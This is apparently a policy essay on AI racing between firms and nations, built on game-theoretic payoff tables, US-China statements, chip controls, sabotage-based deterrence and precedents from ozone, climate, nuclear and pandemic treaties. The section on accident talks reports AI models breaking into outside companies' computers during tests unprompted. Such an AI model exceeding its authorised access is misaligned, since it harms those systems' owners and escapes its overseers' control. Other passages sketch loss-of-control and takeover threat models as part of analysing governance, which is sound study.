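The models reach different conclusions about information partly because companies learn different things in each:

| Model | What a company knows about its rivals | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Nothing, or how capable they are | A level of safety, once |
| Polborn | How much each wants to win | A level of restriction, once |
| Gan | Everything that matters to its choice | One speed for the whole period |
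| Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026 | Their progress, at once or after a delay | Its speed at every moment |
| Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026 | Whether they have stopped, at once or after a delay, and perhaps not whether they are rational | When to stop for good |

When each company makes a single choice, learning how capable a rival is can be dangerous, because a company that finds its rival is close has a reason to cut corners. If companies can respond to each other, knowing what a rival is doing becomes more useful, because each can slow down on condition that the other does. By reporting only whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace, an evaluator might provide most of the benefit without revealing who was ahead.

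Apart from the possible irrational rival in *Racing to Ruin*, every company in these models is rational, and all of them agree on how dangerous the technology is. The assumption that they agree is probably the less realistic one. Executives disagree widely about the risk, and one who thinks it negligible will behave like Polborn's most reckless competitor, however rational she is. Even if her rivals could monitor everything she did, they would have no promise from her to rely on. They would need evidence that changed her mind or a common rule that bound her whatever she believed.

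## Why do governments treat AI as a race between nations?

A government can end a race between its own companies by imposing a common rule, but no higher authority can impose one on governments. A state that wants its rival to slow down has to persuade, bargain with or threaten it. Even a state with no wish to dominate anyone may keep racing because it cannot be sure what its rival intends.

One state arms itself to feel safe, its neighbour sees the new weapons as a threat and arms in reply, and both end up poorer and less safe. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. AI probably makes it worse, because governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that tests of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments can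 easily disagree about who is ahead.

### Two versions of the race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Pausing means putting safety first, so a state that pauses can still reach superintelligence, but more slowly.

Suppose the two states are equally capable. If both race or both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses has an 82 percent chance. But if a racing state wins, its AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for both states.

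Let a safe win be worth 100 points and a safe loss 0. If a catastrophe is worth −100, the model gives these average results, with state A's score first:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 50, 50 | 6, 57 |
| A races | 57, 6 | 28, 28 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A and B each score more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 28 points each instead of 50.

Now suppose both governments think a catastrophe would be much worse, at −500:

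| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 50, 50 | −43, 8 |
| A races | 8, −43 | −33, −33 |

This is an assurance game. A would rather pause if B pauses, but still races if B races, because pausing alone would remove little of the danger and give up most of A's chance of winning.

Governments' beliefs about the likelihood of a catastrophe, and about what losing would mean, matter in the same way. With these chances of winning, a state would rather join its rival's pause than exploit it when

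chance of catastrophe × (value of winning − value of catastrophe) > 0.39 × (value of winning − value of losing).

The 0.39 comes from the advantage of racing alone, which adds 32 percentage points to the chance of winning and so accounts for 39 percent of the 82. The formula gives the lowest chance of catastrophe at which a state would join a pause:

| Value of a catastrophe | If losing is worth 0 | If losing is worth 50 |
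|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 19% |
| −100 | 19% | 10% |
| −500 | 6% | 3% |

A government in the top left corner of the table thinks losing to its rival would be as bad as a catastrophe, so it would exploit the rival's pause even at a 35 percent risk of catastrophe. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". At AI researchers' median estimates of existential risk, 5 or 10 percent, only some of the governments in the table would pause.

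A joint pause can also fail when one state is ahead of the other. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice, and a catastrophe has a payoff of −200. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The rival races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

Roussel and colleagues treat each country as a single rational player. They acknowledge that a US president's party also has to win an election every four years, and may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

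### What Washington and Beijing say

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". The plan begins by declaring that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

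Democrats have used similar language. Senator Chuck Schumer warned that a country that falls behind China on AI "will fall behind everywhere". Members of the Biden administration privately told Axios that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting there first.

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump answered the September 2026 call for pacing by saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its lead to China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to be accountable for what they build but also stressed staying ahead. Trump and Johnson both accepted the need for some "guardrails".

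China's Foreign Ministry replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. Its remarks, as quoted in the state newspaper Global Times, included no offer to slow down. Qi (2026) interviewed Chinese analysts for an article in the same newspaper, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, and they saw the call for pacing as another way to hold China back. One of them, Ma Jihua, said American companies "want others to slow down while they keep running".

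A state newspaper's choice of experts is better evidence of Beijing's public position than of what its officials believe. But the suspicion is understandable. When Dario Amodei proposed pacing, he also called for tighter limits on selling chips to China and said democracies should slow down only as far as their lead allowed. A Chinese official could reasonably read that as a plan to stay ahead, even if Amodei's main concern was safety, which makes this an example of the security dilemma.

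### The case for racing

The best argument for racing is that the loser might never recover. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how advanced AI could find an enemy's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down the missiles that survived a first strike. The enemy could then no longer deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. They compare the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. AI surveillance could also make a dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow, so people who fear Chinese domination may fear that it would be permanent.

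The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But even a modest chance of permanent subjugation by a rival could be enough to make a government race.

Restraint is also hard to verify. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets.

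*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes racing but gives an example of why a government might do it. Suppose American leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. They also believe that holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China builds it and either loses control or dominates the United States. If they consider all these outcomes equally bad, they will build it because the risk is lower. If an agreement lowered the risk from China to 5 percent, they would hold back.

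Some people favour racing for the sake of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals could spend part of its lead on making AI safe. This argument could appeal even to someone who fears losing control of AI more than they fear China. But it works only if the lead is large and the leader uses it for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration plans to do so.

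### Who promoted the idea of a race?

Technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to their advantage, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, cited China when they pressed for more military spending on AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

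Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his argument. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and mainly buys shares in energy, chip and data centre companies.

Profit does not fully explain why governments treat AI as a race, and a company's warning can be true even if the company makes money from it. Transformer also describes researchers who worried about catastrophic risks from AI and helped to shape the Biden administration's policy of slowing China down. The officials who spoke to Axios seem to have believed in the race, since they had little reason to repeat a lobbyist's slogan in private.

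Whether China is racing therefore matters more. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks the actual race to build AI that matches humans is mostly between American companies. Rendall and colleagues agree that China is not obviously racing, and note that neither China nor the United States has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded the first nuclear weapons. According to the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026), Beijing treats AI as infrastructure and has concentrated on putting it into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

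These sources overlap more than they appear to. Transformer based much of its article on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with the article's author and Transformer's editor. Rendall and colleagues also cite his work.

There is also evidence that China is competing to lead in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that China announced a plan in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and that President Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2025 the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

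China is clearly competing to lead the AI industry. There is much weaker evidence that its government is rushing to build superintelligence before the United States does, though a government doing so might well keep it secret. Arbel and Tokson worry that American talk of a race could start one, because each country's spending gives the other a reason to spend more.

### Chip controls and the size of the lead

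In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The aim was to preserve America's lead by slowing China, which in principle could leave more time for safety.

The Trump administration has also used the race to justify selling chips. The race argument is a poor guide to policy because it can support both blocking and selling the same kind of product. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* reports that David Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" when he defended exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In 2025 the administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, and it later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as evidence that the US government has not consistently behaved as though it were in a race.

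Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the American lead over China, measured by each country's best models, at two to three months in 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. The lead might have shrunk faster without the controls, so this does not prove they failed. The White House estimates that the United States still has 74 percent of the world's computing power.

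If American models are three months ahead, delaying all of them by six months would put China three months ahead only if Chinese companies kept up their speed while American ones waited, and part of that speed comes from copying. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its models to work through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which the companies could use to train their own.

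Arbel and Tokson conclude that American progress speeds up Chinese progress. An American delay would therefore probably shorten the American lead by less than the length of the delay, although Chinese companies also do original research and could continue without anyone to copy.

Arbel and Tokson also object to the word "race" because AI has no finish line. The United States won the space race when it landed people on the Moon, but a country with the best AI model this month may not have it next month. Some technological leads do last, and they mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, which both depend on manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. They think AI is different because its methods spread through published papers, employees who change jobs and the models themselves.

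This argument works well for ordinary AI progress but is weaker for AI that can rapidly improve itself, because a lead of a few months might grow instead of disappearing. Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow such a system down, but they accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages.

### Why a decisive prize makes racing more dangerous

Katzke and Futerman assume, as supporters of racing do, that the first country to build superintelligence could overpower every other army. They argue that racing would be dangerous for that reason.

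A rival that believed this would have a strong reason to attack before the project was finished. The United States might try to keep the project secret, but it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. If Chinese spies could steal the results, China would keep up and the race would achieve little. If they could not, China would have more reason to attack. China might not attack if it expected to win, but the race would then have to be close, leaving neither side time for safety.

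A prize this large also makes losing control of the AI more likely and more harmful. For one country to overpower all the others, its AI would probably have to improve too fast for them to catch up, which would also leave its own engineers little time to learn how to control it. If they lost control, an AI strong enough to defeat every other army could also defeat their own country's.

Even a superintelligence under human control could threaten the country that built it. A few officials or executives would hold more power than the rest of the state and could use that power to stage a coup. Katzke and Futerman therefore doubt that an American victory in the race would protect democracy.

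They conclude from these dangers that the race is an assurance game and that checks on an agreement could be "far from perfect". Whether such imperfect checks are enough depends on how much governments fear a catastrophe. In the second payoff table, where a catastrophe is worth −500, each state should pause if it sees at least a 20 percent chance that the other will. If a catastrophe is worth −200, that threshold rises to 79 percent. A government only slightly more afraid of catastrophe than of losing would still want very good inspections.

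Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could manage this, because a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary commercial AI. That may be harder to believe in 2026 than it was in 2024, because the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell chatbots, and they use many of the same chips and data centres for both.

Their argument also assumes that leaders understand the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This would make a war to prevent superintelligence less likely, but it would also make those politicians less interested in an agreement.

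### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of restraint that does not require trust. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower dared to launch nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate. Under their proposal, a country would not try to gain total dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. One of Hendrycks's two co-authors is Alexandr Wang, whose advertisement about winning the AI war had appeared less than two months before the proposal.

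The sabotage would start with spying and escalate only as far as necessary. Hackers or bribed employees could secretly corrupt a model while it was being trained. If that failed, a rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defence is impractical because missiles can destroy any data centre above ground, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build.

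In the first payoff table, racing alone scores only 7 points more than pausing together. If sabotage left the racing state with nothing, a 13 percent chance of it succeeding would make pausing the better choice. The threat could therefore work even if most attempts at sabotage failed.

The main objection is that countries may not believe the threat. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a rival would have to sabotage an AI project before it did any harm, perhaps while it still looked like an ordinary business. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an AI project. Cyberattacks would be less dangerous, but nobody knows whether they would stop a determined government for long. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's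 AI rapidly improving itself.

If countries do believe the threat, mistakes become more dangerous. Nobody has agreed how advanced a project must be before a rival may attack it, so a government could bomb a data centre that was only running chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres far from cities, agreeing in advance on how each side would respond and allowing inspections. These measures would require much of the cooperation between the two countries that the threat was supposed to replace.

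### Talks about accidents

An AI system could also break into another country's computers without anyone ordering it to, as American models have already done to outside companies during tests. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that neither government has a clear way to convince the other that such a break-in was an accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits.

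*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that U.S. and Chinese officials had already begun talking that month, while Trump was publicly rejecting calls for restraint. In November Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more guarded, calling the discussions "a work in progress" with nothing to announce on November 10, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

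Neither a hotline nor shared testing methods would limit how fast either country develops AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump is willing to talk partly out of confidence that America is ahead. If so, the talks may become harder to continue as China catches up.

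## When have countries acted together against a shared danger?

Rival governments have sometimes limited a dangerous activity even though nobody could force them to. Almost every country stopped making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the United States and the Soviet Union banned most kinds of nuclear test less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Agreements on climate change and pandemics have achieved much less. The successful treaties either left countries worse off if they stayed out than if they joined, or covered only what each side could see the other doing. Some of the conditions that helped those treaties also apply to AI, especially the small number of leading developers, but a government that held back on AI would give up far more than any government gave up over ozone.

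### Why a treaty that would achieve a lot is hard to keep

A country can refuse to sign a treaty and can usually leave one it has signed, so a treaty lasts only if each member does better by staying in. Economists call such a treaty self-enforcing. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) worked out how many countries a self-enforcing treaty can keep as members.

Suppose ten identical countries share a danger, and each country that cooperates gives all ten, itself included, 1 unit of benefit. If each country gives up more than 1 unit by cooperating, none will do it alone, but all ten may gain if everyone does. The only threat the cooperating countries have is to stop cooperating if one of them leaves.

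| | Cooperating costs 9.5 | Cooperating costs 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's gain if all ten cooperate | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Gain for each of the other nine if they carry on after one leaves | −0.5 | 6.5 |
| What the nine do | Stop | Carry on |
| What the country that left gets | 0 | 9 |
| Members of a treaty that lasts | 10 | 3 |
| Total gain, out of the total possible | 5 of 5 | 22.5 of 75 |

In the first column, the treaty holds because the other nine countries would stop cooperating if one left. In the second, stopping would hurt them, so they would continue, and the country that leaves gets 9 units instead of 7.5. Others then leave until only three remain, when one more departure would make cooperation pointless for the last two.

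In general, if there are N countries, each one's cooperation is worth d to every country and cooperating costs c, the threat is believable only when

d × (N − 1) ≤ c.

If every country joins a treaty, each gains dN − c, which under this condition can't be more than d. A worldwide treaty can therefore last without outside enforcement only when it achieves little.

Barrett's result holds even if countries hardly discount the future, so planning further ahead would not make the treaty in the second column work. Barrett also considered countries that always keep their promises and found that this makes little or no difference, because an honest country can decline to promise anything. The model leaves out a lot, including differences between countries and any threat other than giving up. The ozone treaty succeeded partly because its members could make a better threat.

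### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, acknowledges that the starting conditions for protecting the ozone layer were unusually good. Ozone loss harms every country, mainly through skin cancer, and replacing CFCs was fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to sell the replacements. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that some influential countries would have gained even by acting alone, so they hardly faced a collective action problem.

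When countries signed the Montreal Protocol, the science was less settled than people now remember. The first version of the treaty required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Firmer evidence followed within about a year, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out these chemicals completely.

Members also agreed not to trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries that stayed out. In the example where cooperating costs 2.5 units, suppose such a ban reduces a lone outsider's payoff by 2 units. Leaving would then give a country 7 units instead of 9, which is less than the 7.5 it gets by staying. If the harm from the ban grows in proportion to the number of members, outsiders gain by joining once seven countries have joined.

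Members never had to use the ban against an outsider. The threat was believable because members had their own reasons to carry it out, since without the ban production would have moved to countries outside the treaty.

India, which was planning to make more CFCs, at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. It joined after rich countries set up a fund to pay poorer members' costs. By July 2007, the rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion.

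### Climate change

In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20 percent cut in worldwide carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. By 2004 emissions had risen 32 percent.

Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to get countries to join, get them to comply and require large cuts, and that solving one of these problems tends to make another worse. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions targets only for rich countries, which were to cut by about 5 percent on average. The United States stayed out, and Canada joined but in 2005 had emissions 30 percent above its target.

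Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period as a penalty. But each country had to agree to its own next limit, so it could cancel the penalty by asking for a generous one. It could also leave the protocol, as Canada announced it would in 2011.

World trade rules let the injured party punish the violator. In 2003 the European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including Florida citrus, in response to illegal US tariffs on steel. President Bush, who faced an election the next year and needed to win Florida, dropped the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. In this case, an approaching election helped enforce an international agreement.

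A trade ban like the one in the Montreal Protocol would be much harder to use for climate change. Almost every product takes energy to make, and two identical products from the same country can cause very different emissions. A ban on all trade with a large country would hurt the countries imposing it, so few people would believe the threat, and the ban might start a trade war.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 let countries choose their own targets and set no penalty for missing them. Solar panels and batteries have since become much cheaper, which has probably done more to reduce emissions than any threat in a treaty. This fits Barrett's view that targets matter mainly as a way to change technology. The Montreal Protocol has also limited warming, because CFCs warm the planet. According to a study Barrett cites, by 2007 it had cut greenhouse gases by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol was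 meant to.

The comparison with ozone does not isolate the effect of treaty design, however, because gradual warming helps some countries while harming others, and giving up fossil fuels was always going to cost far more than giving up CFCs.

### Nuclear weapons

Agreements between two parties are easier to enforce because each can respond to cheating by cheating too. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation. If one stops, the other will too, since by assumption neither gains by cooperating alone.

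The superpowers mostly limited what they could check from a distance. Their 1963 treaty with Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where violations could be detected from radioactive fallout and other signs. They could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the treaty left out underground tests, which continued for decades. In 1972 they froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could count. They did not limit the warheads on each missile, and both sides added more.

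The treaty banning biological weapons, which opened for signature in 1972, included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

Inspectors gained real access only after relations between the United States and the Soviet Union improved. Under a 1987 treaty, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. The United States left that treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

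The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was an attempt at something closer to a worldwide rule. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today. The treaty deserves some of the credit, though many countries also held back because a superpower protected them or because they feared sanctions. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined but later withdrew and built a bomb.

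Neither superpower gave up its ability to destroy the other. The agreements lowered the danger and saved money without requiring either side to accept defeat. Some American and Chinese leaders think losing the lead in AI would mean defeat.

### Pandemics

A country benefits from its own hospitals and vaccine stocks whether or not its neighbours prepare, but it has much less reason to report a new outbreak quickly. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and within days many countries banned flights from southern Africa. International rules already required governments to report such dangers, but governments that failed to do so faced no penalty.

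The threat in Barrett's model is also unlikely to work here. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that coalition members punish a country that leaves by reducing their own efforts, which hurts them as well. It is hard to imagine a government letting a disease spread at home to punish a neighbour for hiding an outbreak.

In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement after more than three years of talks. Under the plan, countries would share samples and genetic data from dangerous new germs. In return, participating drug companies would offer the WHO 20 percent of the vaccines and medicines they made during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. But governments postponed the detailed rules for this exchange, and they could not sign the agreement until they had settled those rules. The WHO gained no power to punish anyone.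 The United States, which was leaving the organisation, did not take part.

Pandemic preparedness has also been short of money. A World Bank fund launched in 2022 raised about $2 billion in its first year or so, while the estimated shortfall was about $10 billion a year. Free riding and the lack of any penalty for not contributing explain this better than doubt about the danger or its invisibility, since Covid-19 had killed millions of people and was still a recent memory.

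AI differs from all four cases in some respects:

| | Gain from acting alone | Certainty of the harm | Substitutes | Can others see cheating? | What enforces the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Enough for some large countries | Disputed at first, then firm | Cheap | Mostly | Trade ban, with aid for poorer countries |
| Climate | Small | Warming is certain, but its danger points are not | Expensive at first, now cheaper | Mostly | Almost nothing |
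| Nuclear weapons | Small if a rival keeps building | Very high | An ally's protection, for some countries | Large tests and launchers, yes | Retaliation, inspections and sanctions |
| Pandemics | Large for a country's own defences, small for early warning | High, but the timing is unknown | Preparedness costs little next to a pandemic | Often not in the first weeks | Almost nothing |
| AI | Disputed | Disputed | None that is equally useful | Data centres, partly; research, hardly | Nothing yet |

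### Experiments with real money

Four cases are too few to separate these causes, so researchers have also built small versions of the problem in which they can change one thing at a time.

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into the group's shared account. If the account reached €120, everyone in the group kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability they knew in advance.

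| Chance of losing everything | Average kept after paying nothing, if the group fails | Kept after paying a fair share, if the group succeeds | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

Half the groups narrowly failed even when failure was almost certain to ruin them. Safety in this game cost half of everyone's money, so it was worth buying only if the chance of loss was above 50 percent. The bottom row is therefore less discouraging than it may look for AI, where researchers' median estimates of existential risk are 5 or 10 percent. If safety cost 2 percent of what people had, a 5 percent chance of losing everything would be reason enough to pay.

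In 2012 Barrett and another economist, Astrid Dannenberg, ran an experiment in which groups of ten had to buy enough chips between them to avoid a large loss. Some groups knew they needed 150 chips, while others faced an unknown target between 100 and 200. Groups that knew the target usually met it, but cooperation collapsed in the others. Uncertainty about the size of the loss reduced cooperation much less.

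Suppose each of the ten players would lose €15 in a disaster and a chip costs €1. If the target is known to be 150 and the group has 149, the last chip saves its buyer €15. This is an assurance game, in which contributing pays if enough others contribute too. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the buyer. The players then face a collective action problem again, because each loses money by buying a chip that would benefit the group.

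Later experiments found the same pattern, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, although players facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than players facing no threshold.

Those players were protecting themselves. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) asked whether people would protect a resource for later strangers who could never repay them. Groups of five shared a pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing.

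About 68 percent of players took no more than their fair share of 10. The pools still collapsed, because one or two greedy players could empty them. Only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second group were still full, and none lasted to the fourth group.

Hauser and colleagues then had players vote, and everyone received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived until the game ended. A majority could now restrain the greedy players, and players willing to sacrifice no longer feared that others would make their sacrifice useless. When the vote bound only three of the five players, the benefit mostly disappeared. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84 percent of pools lasted 15 generations with full voting, compared with 1.5 percent with partial voting.

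The size of the sacrifice affected a pool's survival more than the chance that another group would follow. Lowering that chance by 10 percentage points made the pool 4.6 points less likely to survive, while lowering the amount the group could safely take by 10 units made it 14.6 points less likely.

The findings of Hauser and colleagues are fairly good evidence that a minority can ruin a shared future even when most people care about it. They support a common rule for AI companies more than a treaty, because a majority of countries cannot bind a country that disagrees. Hauser and colleagues compared partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol.

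Voting also seems to help when the threshold is uncertain. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, told some players only that the safe limit was between 30 and 50 units. Groups refilled the pool 85 percent of the time with voting and 23 percent without. However, the players voted directly on how much to take, and Balmford and colleagues mention other research in which elected representatives made cooperation worse.

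Weaker measures have helped less. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020), players could punish others in their own generation, which helped only partly. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages between players improved the results but did not change the behavior of committed free riders.

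The stakes in all these games were tiny. Balmford and colleagues offered players a bonus of at most $1. They cite evidence that larger payments change behaviour little in such games, but no experiment has had stakes close to what a government or a trillion-dollar company would give up.

### An experiment on racing

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or both got 50 if they were level. A winner who had played unsafely could lose everything, and the chance of this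 rose with their share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

People didn't play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted. People's general taste for risk didn't predict their choices either.

The rules of the game may explain the first result. In a nine-round game, two players who always play safely tie with 59 points each. If one of them plays a single unsafe round, she wins the whole prize and averages 103 points at the 60 percent maximum, or 99 at the 90 percent maximum.

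The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, which is weaker evidence because some patterns appear by chance. Among players who had just played safely, the odds of switching to an unsafe move were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafely as if the rival had played safely. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure was only about 1.3 and could have been chance. The effect in the paper's title, that players take more risks when they fall behind, was statistically significant in one analysis but not in another.

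The experiment therefore modestly supports the idea that people copy a rival's recklessness. It can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition, because every player had a rival. In addition, the danger fell only on the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit the loser as well.

### How AI compares

AI companies have much more to lose from a limit than CFC makers did. DuPont, the largest of those makers, earned only about 2 percent of its revenue from CFCs and could sell the replacements. OpenAI and Anthropic have little to sell except AI, and no safer product is as useful as a frontier model. If safety research produced an equally useful one at a similar price, companies would have much less reason to resist a limit, just as cheap solar power has made climate policy easier.

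In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, uncertainty about where the threshold lay undermined cooperation, and countries negotiating over AI also face that kind of uncertainty. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that there is no agreed measure of what AI systems can do or of how well people can control them, and so no agreed point at which the gap between capability and control becomes dangerous. Evidence about which capabilities make a loss of control likely would therefore probably help negotiators more than better estimates of how many people a catastrophe would kill. The Montreal Protocol is a reason not to wait for certainty, since governments started with modest cuts and tightened them as the evidence improved.

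Verification for AI is roughly where it was for nuclear tests in the early 1960s. Satellites can see the data centres used for huge training runs, which makes those runs a little like tests in the atmosphere, while better algorithms and small experiments are harder to detect, more like underground tests. An agreement that limited only large training runs might push work towards the research it left out, as nuclear testing moved underground. Counting chips also does not show what they are being used for, and someone can copy a finished model onto a portable drive.

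The small number of leading AI developers makes an agreement easier. Most are in the United States and China, and in Barrett's model two countries can sustain an agreement that ten could not. But the agreement holds only if each country can punish the other's violations in time. A country that found its rival had built more missiles than agreed could build more of its own, but one that discovered a secret AI project a year late might never catch up. More countries will also be able to build dangerous AI if computing becomes cheaper.

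Control over the concentrated chip supply is the nearest equivalent to Montreal's trade ban. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Countries that accepted limits on AI could supply one another and refuse to supply anyone else. The existing American chip controls don't work this way, because China cannot get them lifted by agreeing to slow down. They also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and once it has one, threatening to cut off its supply will have much less effect.

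Finally, a catastrophe would also harm whoever won the race, as a nuclear war would have. If one reckless developer could cause it, cooperation among the others would do little good. But the need for everyone to cooperate could help an agreement hold. In Barrett's ten-country example, members stay in when they believe the arrangement will collapse if they leave. Governments would first have to believe that AI poses this danger, and many do not.

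### The cases people remember

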